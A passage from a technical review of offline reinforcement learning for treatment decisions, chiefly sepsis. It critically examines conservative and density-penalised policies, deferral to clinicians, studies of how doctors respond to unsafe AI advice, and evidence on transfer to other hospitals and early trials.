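The results for conservative Q-learning are also mixed. The guard raised its reward but also its estimated mortality, by 0.67 points, more than the standard deviation between training runs for either version. Yan and colleagues rely mainly on two-dimensional plots as evidence that the guard kept patients in familiar states. In these plots, the guarded policies' states overlap the records, while the unguarded policies' states spread beyond them. Such plots distort distances, so a count of steps outside the boundary would have been more informative.

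A more basic concern is that the 13 variables leave out blood pressure, which vasopressors are meant to raise, and lactate. Two patients could have the same recorded state even if one has normal blood pressure and the other is in deep shock, and under the guard a given dose would count as equally well supported for both.

### Penalties that grow with distance from the data

A hard boundary treats a patient just outside it like one far away. In their 2026 study of heart pumps, Tumay and colleagues used a gradual penalty instead. They also trained the policy on simulated courses, and from the reward at each step they subtracted

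λ × tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0))

Here p(s′, a) measures how densely the records cluster around the next state s′ and treatment a. The penalty begins when log p falls below the threshold τ, and the tanh function keeps it between 0 and λ. Because the formula includes the next state, it can penalise a common treatment that leads to a state rarely seen in the records.

The team compared five ways of estimating density. On the pump data, two gave a penalty of zero throughout training and so provided no protection. The other results came from six-hour courses in a patient simulator. One version of the method had the highest score for lowering pump support in stable patients. A guarded policy from Yan and colleagues' framework kept patients more stable than any of the density-penalised policies, but it changed the pump level more often and did little to reduce support. No method was best on all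 three measures.

In 2025 Tumay and colleagues reported that their earlier method earned 28 per cent more reward than other offline methods and scored 82.6 per cent higher on clinical measures. In the newer comparison, that method made the smallest changes to pump support but did poorly at reducing it, so a large advantage in one comparison may not hold in another.

The researchers also removed between 22 and 27.5 per cent of the data from three simulated robot tasks to make the data sparse. The best detector of unfamiliar cases usually produced the best policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, however, a policy with the best detector scored 95.5 and one with a poor detector scored 113.0. The poor detector may have helped because it gave nearly everything a large penalty, which kept the policy close to the data.

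The team chose the penalty's strength λ using 100 trial episodes in a simulator, which a hospital could not do with patients. The pump simulator is also a learned model, so its predictions for unstable patients at low pump levels may be extrapolations. Abiomed, which makes the pump, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari uses a simpler measure, the average distance from each recorded decision to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30 per cent of decisions closest to their neighbours incur no penalty, and the rest lose more reward the farther they are from theirs. Implicit Q-learning then trains on the adjusted rewards. This addresses its weakness with rare treatments, because an isolated case with a good outcome now counts for less. The program calculates all the penalties before training, so they add almost nothing to the training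 time.

On Hopper the penalty raised the average score from 80 to 99 and made the results far more consistent across five training runs. On two other robot tasks it made little difference. The sepsis results are harder to interpret:

| Measure on sepsis records | Implicit Q-learning | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in a patient's last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
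| Estimated gain in value over doctors' choices | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Average difference in vasopressor dose | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Wanjari takes the change from a negative to a positive gain as a sign of active improvement, but each program's gain is calculated from its own value estimates, and the two programs learned from different rewards. Agreement with doctors in the last few steps is not clearly a good sign either, since for patients who died it means choosing the treatments they gave shortly before death.

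### Guarded learning on simulated patients

Researchers can test a cautious policy by running it in a simulator. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of many sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Each simulator combines simplified equations for the patient's physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's records, and tracks six measurements under three treatments.

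For the offline test, the team trained on 100 simulated patients and held out 10. The simulated doctor was a program that had already learned by trial and error on each patient. The team used its decisions to train ordinary deep Q-learning and guarded conservative Q-learning, which adds Yan and colleagues' guard to the conservative penalty. When the next state and treatment fall outside the supported region, the guarded method replaces their estimated value with a large negative number.

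The table gives the average organ failure score after 96 hours, where lower is better. The simulated doctor's score was 5.16.

| Source of the training data | Deep Q-learning | Guarded conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| All training patients | 9.34 | 7.06 |
| A group of similar patients | 7.74 | 7.00 |
| The test patient's own simulator | 7.81 | 5.82 |

The first row is the closest to real use, because a hospital has no simulator of a patient who has just arrived. In that row, the guarded policy scored 2.3 points better than ordinary deep Q-learning, kept lactate in the safe range 90 per cent of the time, against 79, and stayed closer to the training data. Ordinary deep Q-learning has neither the conservative penalty nor the guard, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

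None of the offline policies matched the simulated doctor in this test, but that doctor was unusually hard to beat because it had trained on the same patient it was treating. Caution prevented much of the harm but did not improve on the care in the records. A second set of simulated patients, with acute low blood pressure, gave a slightly more hopeful result. When trained on a patient's own simulator, the guarded policy kept blood pressure at 65 mmHg or above for 86 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for a program that had learned by trial and error on the same patient. With 10 test patients and wide variation between them, that difference could easily be chance.

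### Joining the records of different patients

Researchers can also try to fill the gaps in the data instead of restricting the policy. Shin and colleagues' method, TreatStitch, creates new courses of treatment from pieces of old ones. It compares a patient who did badly with one who did well, looking for a point in each course where the two patients' states were similar. It then joins the beginning of the bad course to the end of the good one. If no states are similar enough, a neural network generates a short series of states to connect them, and other networks supply the treatments and rewards.

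They tested the method on EpiCare, a set of eight simulated diseases, using conservative Q-learning as the learning algorithm. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | 131,072 courses | 1,024 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| With joined courses | 57.9 | 35.6 |
| With joined courses and invented connections | 58.1 | 40.1 |
| With courses generated from scratch by a diffusion model | 38.5 | 12.1 |

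When data were scarce, the method more than doubled the score and recovered about 63 per cent of the loss from having 128 times fewer courses. Generating whole patients from scratch made the results worse. These scores come from running the policies on simulated patients, which gives stronger evidence than estimating them from past records.

On MIMIC-III, joined courses brought the policy's doses closer to the doctors' and improved its off-policy scores. These gains are less meaningful because Luo and colleagues had shown that randomly chosen treatments could outscore doctors' choices on the same kind of measure.

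One reason to doubt that joined courses are safe to use with hospital data is that they over-represent lucky outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 patients in some state recover. If the program adds 40 joined courses that pass through that state and all end well, the data will contain 100 recoveries out of 140, or 71 per cent, although no patient's chance of recovery has changed.

The join can also credit the wrong treatment. According to the published formula, the last treatment before the join comes from the patient who did badly, but the next state comes from the patient who did well. If the first patient received no vasopressor and the second received a high dose, the joined record will show the benefit of the high dose following no vasopressor.

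Shin and colleagues give a proof that joined courses stay close to real ones, but the proof does not cover this mismatch. They also measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of measurements, which does not depend on the size of the numbers. If the measurements are scaled so that zero is average, a mildly ill patient and a severely ill one with the same pattern of abnormal results can count as identical. A joined course may therefore add apparent coverage in the states where real evidence is missing.

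### Does caution amount to copying doctors?

A policy restricted to what doctors did may offer them nothing new. Yan and colleagues argue that conservative Q-learning can only encourage imitation, and Wanjari writes that implicit Q-learning collapses into copying on the sepsis data. Their figures suggest that both methods imitate doctors less closely than this. The conservative Q-learning policy departed from doctors' doses in about a fifth of decisions and had a higher estimated reward, while the implicit Q-learning policy chose a different treatment in almost a third.

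A policy that stays within the data can still, in principle, improve on doctors' decisions. Doctors disagree, and a policy can learn which of their common choices works best in each state. It can also combine one doctor's good early decisions with another's good later ones. The guard in Yan and colleagues' system limits the policy to a region but lets it choose treatments other than the most common one there, so the policy could match doctors only 55 per cent of the time and still count as supported.

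Zhang and colleagues' simulations showed that the best level of caution depends on how good the doctors are, which a hospital does not know in advance. It would have to choose the penalty's strength by comparing policies on past records, but the available tests often cannot rank the policies reliably.

### When common care is poor care

These methods measure how often doctors made a treatment decision, which doesn't show whether the decision was right. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* says that one of the main obstacles to using conservative Q-learning in practice is that suboptimal examples dominate past records. In Festor and colleagues' study, doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of cases. Some of those decisions may have had good reasons, but a density estimate would treat all of them as well-supported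 care.

Explicit safety limits are the best available safeguard against hazardous recommendations, because they do not depend on which treatments were common in the data. Their effect has been modest so far. When Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for four kinds of hazardous decision, it made about 6 per cent fewer of them. Limits also cover only the hazards that their designers anticipated.

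The opposite error is to reject good care because it is rare. If hospitals adopt an effective drug after the records end, the records contain no cases of its use, and every method that relies on them will avoid it. This caution is reasonable for a program with no other evidence, but doctors should not read a low value from a cautious policy as evidence against a treatment, since it may reflect only a lack of data.

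### Caution does not remove confounding

A penalty for sparse data cannot correct bias where data are plentiful. In the earlier example of patients whose records omit their glucose level, doctors stopped treatment in 80.5 per cent of cases, and stopping looked more successful than it would be if applied to everyone. Under every method in this section, stopping would count as the better-supported choice. With β = 2 and a rule μ that picks stopping and continuing equally often, conservative Q-learning would raise the value of stopping by 0.4 points and lower the value of continuing by 1.6, slightly strengthening the wrong advice.

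Making the policy more cautious brings it closer to imitating the doctors, which is also unsafe here. The doctors knew each patient's glucose level and stopped treatment for only 5 of the 100 patients whose level was dangerously low. A policy that copied the recorded proportions perfectly could not identify those 100 patients and would stop treatment for about 80 of them.

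## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar patient and hand over to a clinician?

A deployed system could detect that a patient's state is poorly documented and defer, withholding its recommendation and leaving the decision to the clinician. This is safer than an automatic fallback, such as the AI Clinician's default of no treatment, because a clinician can examine the patient.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a patient is

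The simplest check is to count the past patients in the same state and how many received each treatment. A low count justifies a warning, but an unfamiliar patient can also be placed in a state with a high count, because the program assigns even an outlier to the nearest state. The system therefore also needs to measure how close the new patient is to past ones. Wanjari's training penalty uses the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, and the same measure could serve as a bedside check.

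A patient's overall distance from the average can hide one alarming measurement. Suppose a state has 48 independent, normally distributed measurements. A patient is typical in 47 of them but has a white cell count four standard deviations below average, which happens by chance in about one patient in 30,000. Yet about 7 per cent of ordinary patients are at least as far from the average overall, because small differences across 48 measurements add up. Checking each measurement against its own usual range would catch this patient.

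Another approach is to train an ensemble, a set of models that each learn from a different sample of the records. Researchers usually create these samples by bootstrapping, which draws past patients at random and allows repeats. If the models' predictions for a patient differ widely, the data are not enough to determine the answer.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, used equations that treat the arteries as a simple electrical circuit to estimate quantities missing from sepsis patients' records, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. They then trained an ensemble of 25 neural networks on bootstrapped samples to predict the range of possible outcomes under nine treatments, with a new decision every hour. On average, the networks disagreed more about patients in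 sparse regions of the data. This is encouraging, but all the patients came from one database, and an average does not show how many unfamiliar patients the ensemble would miss.

### Lack of data and variable outcomes

Uncertainty about a patient's outcome is a reason to defer to a clinician only when it comes from a lack of data. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because similar patients can respond differently to the same treatment. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 patients in one state survived, and 2 of 4 in another. The estimated survival rate is 50 per cent in both states, but its standard error is half a percentage point in the first and 25 points in the second. In the first state, a clinician with no further information could not predict the outcome any better than the system. In the second, the true survival rate may be far from 50 per cent, and a clinician may know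 more about such patients than the system could learn from four cases.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | M)] + Var(E[R | M])

Here R is the outcome and M is one of the models of the patient's response that fit the data. The first term is the variability of outcomes under each model, averaged over the models. The second term measures how much the models' predictions differ, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

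Disagreement between networks and the spread of predicted outcomes can move in opposite directions. In the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, disagreement between the networks rose as patients approached death, probably because such states are uncommon and patients deteriorate in many ways. But the spread of predicted outcomes fell sharply, because death was becoming the likely result. A system that deferred to a clinician when predicted outcomes were most variable would therefore hand over less often as its data became sparser.

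The team also proposed a score for choosing treatments:

score(s, a) = β × softmax(Q(s, a)) + (1 − β) × G(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

The softmax function turns the estimated values into positive numbers that add up to one. G is the estimated probability that clinicians would give the treatment, u is the disagreement between networks, and the user sets β and λ. The last term favours treatments whose effects are better known. However, if u is equally high for all nine treatments, subtracting it leaves their order unchanged, and the unfamiliar patient still gets a recommendation. The system would need a separate limit on u to hand such a patient over to a clinician.

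### Why models can agree and still be wrong

The models in an ensemble learn from overlapping data and usually have the same form, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose 5,000 patients received no vasopressor and 70 per cent survived, while another 5,000 received a moderate dose and 76 per cent survived. If researchers fit straight lines to 25 bootstrapped samples and use them to predict survival at twice the moderate dose, almost all the lines will predict between 79 and 85 per cent, even if the true figure is 60 per cent. Neural networks are more flexible, so their predictions may diverge far from the data, but they are not guaranteed to.

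Small samples can also produce false agreement between the models in an ensemble. In the rebuilt AI Clinician, all six patients who received one rare dose survived, so any bootstrapped sample that includes any of them will show 100 per cent survival for that dose. Models that evaluated the dose by those outcomes would agree perfectly, despite having data from so few patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 sepsis study that bootstrapping cannot detect biases or coincidences in the training data.

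Their own system learned from 100 bootstrapped samples and marked each of 30 treatments as accepted, rejected or unobserved. The "unobserved" label is useful because it shows clinicians when the data contain no evidence about a treatment. The rejections are less reliable. The system rejected 69.9 per cent of clinicians' actual choices, nominally with 99 per cent confidence, but the test treats the 100 estimates for each treatment as separate observations. Drawing more samples therefore makes a difference look more significant without adding any patients. If the estimates for two treatments were independent and differed by one standard deviation, the test would almost certainly reject the lower one, even though it would still have about a one in four chance of being the better treatment.

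Agreement among networks does not protect against facts missing from their training data. The networks trained by Nanayakkara and colleagues consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the team allowed the recommendation only if a set share of the networks agreed. But all the networks had learned from records that did not show when families had decided to stop treatment, so their agreement cannot show whether more vasopressor would have helped.

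### Departing from usual care only with enough evidence

A posterior distribution shows how plausible each value of an unknown quantity, such as a survival rate, is given the data. Unlike the bootstrap, it remains wide for the rare dose, where all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the common dose, 148 survived. If every survival rate was equally plausible beforehand, expected survival is 87.5 per cent for the rare dose and 91.4 per cent for the common one, and there is a 54 per cent chance that the rare dose is no better.

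Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, built this comparison into a policy. Their method draws many models of patients' responses from the posterior. Half of the models vote for the best treatment, and the other half test it against the clinicians' usual choice. The policy departs from usual care only if

Pr(value of the new treatment ≤ value of the usual treatment | data) < α

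where α might be 0.05. At 54 per cent, the rare dose would fail the test easily.

The team tried the method on 12,991 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with ten decisions each, 1,000 states and 25 treatments. The resulting policy hardly departed from clinicians' practice. Most of the policies learned by other methods had lower estimated values, so the team concluded that the data could not support an improvement on usual care. However, the training portion contained about 104,000 decisions for 25,000 combinations of state and treatment, or about four each. The test would seldom have had enough evidence to approve a change, so the result does not show that clinicians' choices were the best possible.

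The method also does not hand the decision over to a clinician. When the test fails, the policy recommends the treatment that clinicians gave most often in that state. In a sparse state, that recommendation may reflect only a few decisions about patients unlike the new one.

### Deferring before the patient deteriorates

Some harmful decisions show their effects only later, so a system that waits for immediate danger may hand over too late. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later. Their system defers if

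Pr(V_policy < V_clinician − c) > τ

V_policy is the value if the policy makes the current decision, and V_clinician is the value if the clinician makes it. Both allow for later deferrals. The penalty c accounts for the clinician's time, and τ sets how probable the clinician's advantage must be before the system hands over.

In a simple simulation, the policy's bad choices in three states made a harmful fourth state more likely. The system deferred in those three states, while a version based only on immediate rewards did not defer until the harmful state. Early deferral could interrupt a patient's gradual drift into states outside the data while the patient is still in a familiar one.

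The table shows the main results. Higher values are better, and the scale differs between rows.

| Test | Policy alone | Stand-in for the clinician | With deferral | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, switching to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, a different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

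Sharing the decisions gave better results than the policy alone in every test. It also beat the stand-in for the clinician, although the margin in the first HIV test could be due to chance. But the stand-in was another learned policy in the diabetes testing and a recommended treatment in the HIV testing, so the results do not show how real clinicians would respond to a handover. The method also needs records of clinicians' decisions in the new setting, which a hospital may not have when it first installs the system.

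In one example from each simulation, lack of data accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance when the system first deferred. The system had plenty of evidence that the policy was worse than the stand-in, which is a good reason to defer however variable the outcomes are. These examples are therefore consistent with the idea that variable outcomes alone are no reason to hand over. Accounting for the uncertainty from lack of data mattered most with the real HIV records. When Joshi and colleagues left it out, the results hardly changed in the simulations but fell from 14.8 to 9.3 and from 8.8 to 6.5 in the two HIV tests.

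### Offering a set of treatments

A system can also leave part of the decision to the clinician. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a policy that recommends every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best available. It includes treatment a in state s if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where V*(s) is the value under the best policy and ζ is the accepted loss. Q(s, a) assumes that the clinician will later choose the worst treatment in each recommended set, so the total loss should stay within the limit whichever ones the clinician picks. A clinician could then choose according to side effects or the patient's wishes, which the reward leaves out.

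The team used data on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and allowed only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times in a state. With the margin ζ set at 5 per cent, half of the states had more than one recommended treatment. Sicker patients had fewer options on average. The team suggests this is because the choice of treatment matters more when a patient is unstable. The rule itself may also contribute, because a 5 per cent margin is 4 points if the best value is 80 but 1 point if it is 20.

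The sets of acceptable treatments do not account for uncertainty. In the rebuilt AI Clinician, the rare dose had enough cases to qualify and an average reward of 100, against 84 for the usual treatment. If those averages were the estimated values, the set would include the rare dose and exclude the usual treatment, because 84 is below the cut-off of 95. Liu and colleagues describe a better principle, which is to accept a wider range of alternatives when the estimate for the recommended treatment is uncertain.

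Tang and colleagues found that, in some states, very high doses of both drugs were nearly equivalent to no treatment. They suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would be similar either way. Sparse or confounded data could produce the same result. When a model cannot distinguish between such different treatments, handing over to a clinician would be more sensible than offering both.

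### Warning that recovery is unlikely

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for treatments to avoid instead of the best one to give. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They reason that patient records may show that a treatment usually ends badly even if the records can't show which treatment is best.

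The method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If Q_D(s, a) is the value of a treatment under the best later care, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after giving it. The policy must then satisfy

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If 80 per cent of patients would die after a treatment even with the best later care, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20 per cent of the time. In a dead end the limit is zero for every treatment, so the system can only give a warning. A second network estimates the chance of recovery as a check on the first.

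On sepsis records, the method estimated that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, in some cases 24 hours before death. It also detected significant deterioration four to eight hours before clinicians intervened. These estimates come from past records, so they do not prove that different treatment would have saved anyone. If clinicians had already stopped active treatment for some patients, the model could also wrongly class the resulting deaths as unavoidable.

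Overestimated values make a dangerous state look safer. Fatemi and colleagues note that this reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms, so the absence of a warning is poor evidence that an unfamiliar patient is safe.

### How clinicians respond to advice they doubt

If the system fails to defer, the clinician has to notice when the advice is wrong. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used a version of the AI Clinician retrained on 18,143 patients. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records, the first without AI advice. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed substantially from what clinicians had usually done.

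The clinicians agreed with the system on both drugs in about 42 per cent of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33 per cent when they did not. Explanations increased their confidence in the system and their ratings of its usefulness, but had no clear effect on how often they followed its advice.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying one of them. Negotiation can remove a dangerous part of a recommendation, but it may also produce a combination that the policy would never have chosen, and an estimate of the policy's performance would not apply to that combination.

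Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs. This supports deferring to a clinician, who can obtain information the system lacks. But showing how much data lies behind a recommendation may not be enough to prompt such checks. One display showed how often past clinicians had given each treatment. Some participants found this reassuring, while others worried that it would encourage common mistakes. Clinicians can mistake a low frequency for a sign that a treatment is merely unpopular, so the display should include an explicit warning that the estimate is unreliable.

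### Do clinicians stop unsafe advice?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how doctors respond to safe and unsafe AI advice. Unlike in the previous study, the harmful recommendations were known, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves. They asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. The doctors chose their own doses, saw advice presented as coming from an AI, and could then change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers also asked whether the doctors would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

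| Doctors' response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure is that doctors rejected 92 per cent of unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which they asked for a second opinion without stopping the treatment. A second opinion would probably have prevented the harm if a senior colleague was available. Doctors would have let the unsafe treatment go ahead in about 13 of the 76 cases, and in about six of those they did not ask for a second opinion.

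A researcher playing a nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to change one decision about unsafe advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it.

The doctors in the experiment were probably at their most alert. They had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and had already chosen a dose to compare with the advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the errors were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses could make doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they would be in practice.

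When unsafe advice is rare, review can also block far more safe advice than unsafe advice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond at the rates in the experiment. They would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and miss 17, but they would also stop about 2,870 safe ones. A policy's surprising advice may be its best or its worst, so some of the safe recommendations they stop may be better than usual care, and patients would lose that benefit.

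Explanations did not clearly help doctors tell unsafe advice from safe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 doctors from the same experiment. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each of the four explanations drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that the study was too small to confirm. The doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Festor and colleagues found no increase in attention to the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice, so the doctors apparently did not go back to investigate what was wrong.

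Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against extreme doses, especially if doctors choose their own dose first and can call a senior colleague. It is probably weaker against moderate doses with little evidence behind them. For example, a doctor could have seen the danger to the woman recovering from bypass surgery only by knowing about her operation and the fluid in her lungs. Neither experiment tested a system that withheld its advice for unfamiliar patients, so there is no direct evidence yet that deferral would help doctors catch such cases.

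## Do policies hold up in other hospitals and with real patients?

A policy that looks safe on the records it was trained on may still fail in a hospital with different patients, equipment and practices. Researchers can check for this in the other hospital's past records before anyone uses the policy there, but most do not. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 29 used only versions of the Boston intensive-care database, so they give no evidence about how their policies would perform elsewhere.

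### Tests on records from elsewhere

The AI Clinician is one of the few policies tested on records from other hospitals. Its developers used records from 128 other US hospitals and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the recommended doses. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random, so the pattern is weak evidence that the AI Clinician's advice was right. The test also didn't check whether the patient states defined from Boston data suited the other hospitals, because the program assigned every new patient to one of those states.

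*Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model* (Roggeveen and colleagues, 2021) examined transfer between continents using sepsis records from Boston and Amsterdam, a deep Q-network and the usual four-hour steps. The widest test in the review by Frost and colleagues drew on four sources of records but addressed a narrower question: when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in patients with septic shock. A choice between starting a drug and waiting is much easier to cover than a choice among 25 dose combinations, so this kind of policy probably has a better chance of transferring. Both tests used only past records.

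Moving a policy to another part of the same hospital can be just as difficult. In the emergency care data that Nauka and colleagues examined, hardly any patients had complete records by the sixth hour, so the AI Clinician would have to rely largely on filled-in values. Those values, rather than actual measurements, might then lead it to place a patient in a well-documented state.

### A steroid policy in two databases

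A study of glucocorticoids, steroids that reduce inflammation but whose benefit in sepsis is disputed, shows most clearly how a change of hospital affects a policy's advice. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a conservative Q-learning policy on Boston patients to choose a dose once a day for up to seven days. They then applied it unchanged to patients from eICU, a database of intensive-care units across the United States.

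| | Boston | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,070 | 372 |
| Median organ failure score at the start | 6 | 9 |
| Died | 38.6% | 32.3% |
| Received steroids on the first day | 62.8% | 46.5% |
| Would have received them under the policy | 55.4% | 21.5% |
| Estimated value of doctors' policy | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| Estimated value of learned policy | 1.94 | 1.82 |

In Boston, where the policy was trained, it would have treated 7 percentage points fewer patients than doctors did on the first day. In the other hospitals, which it had not learned from, the difference was 25 points, so it would have treated fewer than half as many patients as doctors did. Its patients there also had worse organ failure than those in Boston.

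Those patients died less often despite their higher scores. Perhaps staff recorded the scores differently, or the entry criteria selected a different kind of patient. Either way, the same score does not seem to indicate the same risk in both databases, and a policy that uses the score to choose a dose cannot account for that.

The advice to wait may come from the way the team chose patients. They left out everyone with no record of steroid treatment and everyone with fewer than three days of data. This excludes patients who died before receiving steroids, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The second database cannot reveal this bias because the team applied the same criteria to it.

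The estimated values are also hard to interpret. Survival earned a reward of 1 and death −1, so with 38.6 per cent of patients dying, the doctors' average in Boston should be about 0.23. The team also tried a reward with small daily bonuses, but these could add at most 1.05 over seven days. The main text does not explain how the doctors' policy reached 1.84. The margins of error also look too narrow. With 372 patients, chance variation in survival gives a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.10 on this scale, but the reported margin for doctors in the second database is about ±0.035.

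Zhang and colleagues point to a two-dimensional plot in which patients from the two databases largely overlap, but they accept that this does not show the policy will transfer. They reasonably describe the policy's recommendations as a source of hypotheses for trials.

### What another hospital's records leave out

Even a flawless test on another hospital's records would be incomplete, because those records contain the states that patients reached under that hospital's doctors. The policy's choices would lead patients to different states.

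Suppose a policy would withhold fluid for the first 12 hours from all 1,000 patients in a second hospital's records. Local doctors did this for only 20 of them. By the next day, 12 of the 20 had reached a state of low fluid and high vasopressor dose that no other patient reached. If everyone responded in the same way, the policy would bring 600 patients to that state, 50 times as many as in the records. Its second-day advice for those patients would then matter a great deal, but researchers could test that advice on only the 12 patients in the records who reached that state. The other patients in the test would have received plenty of fluid.

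For this reason, Zhao regards a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested. By that standard, the steroid policy was less well tested in the second database than in Boston, though its estimated advantage was about the same in both.

Records from other hospitals can still improve coverage if doctors there choose different treatments. A treatment that Boston doctors gave to 1 per cent of patients in a particular clinical state may be routine at another hospital, whose records would then supply more cases. Researchers would have to separate the treatment's effect from other differences between the hospitals, such as staffing, but this is one of the few ways to learn about unusual treatments without a trial.

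### Changes over time

Medical practice also changes over time within a hospital. The AI Clinician's training records ended in 2012, six years before its developers published it. Opinion on steroids in sepsis has shifted repeatedly, as large trials in 2002, 2008 and 2018 gave conflicting results. Doctors probably treated similar patients differently in different years, and pooling those years in one database hides the change.

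Researchers usually test a policy by dividing patients at random, which hides distribution shift because every year contributes to both the training set and the test set. Zhao recommends dividing them by date or by hospital. Training a policy on earlier patients and testing it on later ones exposes it to at least some of the changes it would encounter in use.

Splitting the data by date has the same limitation as testing in another hospital, because the later patients were also treated as their doctors chose. It can show that patients or practice have changed, but not what would happen if the changed hospital used the policy. Zhao argues from how hospitals work rather than from measurements of how quickly policies go out of date, so we can't use the argument to decide how often a hospital should retest a policy.

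### Three trials with 36 participants

Only a trial can show what happens when patients receive the treatments a policy chooses. Of the 50 studies Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested policies only on past records, two used simulated patients, and three ran trials with people. Those trials had 36 participants in total, none of whom were in intensive care or being treated for sepsis.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested insulin doses for hospital patients. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) adjusted the electrical pulses from an implanted device that relieves tremor and slow movement. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues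 (2026) tested an app that plans exercises, drinking and toilet visits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery.

| Trial | Participants and length | Safety limits | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 patients, up to 5 days | Doctors confirmed doses twice a day and could reject them | Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 patients, sessions of 5 to 20 minutes at monthly visits | Close supervision; pulses never stronger than the clinicians' setting | 20 to 55% less energy, with similar symptom control on most measures |
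| Fan and colleagues | 16 men, 3 months | Preset limits on changes; clinicians reviewed low-confidence advice | Median leaks per day fell from 7 to 4 |

The insulin trial came closest to ordinary hospital care. Patients' glucose was in the target range for 61 per cent of the first 24 hours and 86 per cent of the last 24, and the time spent below the range hardly changed. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous side effect of insulin, but with only 16 patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17 per cent (95 per cent upper confidence limit).

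The trial had no comparison group. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, ate standard meals and had their doses reviewed daily, so they would probably also have improved on doses their doctors chose.

The trial's entry rules kept its patients similar to those in the training data. The policy had learned from 12,981 inpatients without acute illness or surgery, and the trial excluded people with severe complications of diabetes or a planned operation. This was sensible for a first trial, but it means the team tested the policy on the kind of patients for whom it had the strongest evidence.

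Gao and colleagues addressed coverage more directly. Standard brain stimulators deliver pulses of constant strength, while the learned policy adjusted the strength every two seconds in response to brain signals. To obtain varied training data, the team first let the device choose strengths at random between a lower limit and the clinicians' usual setting. After each monthly visit, they added the new data and updated the policies, then tested the best candidates at the next visit. These tests could reveal whether a policy had overrated a setting, which is not possible when a policy is trained on a fixed set of hospital records.

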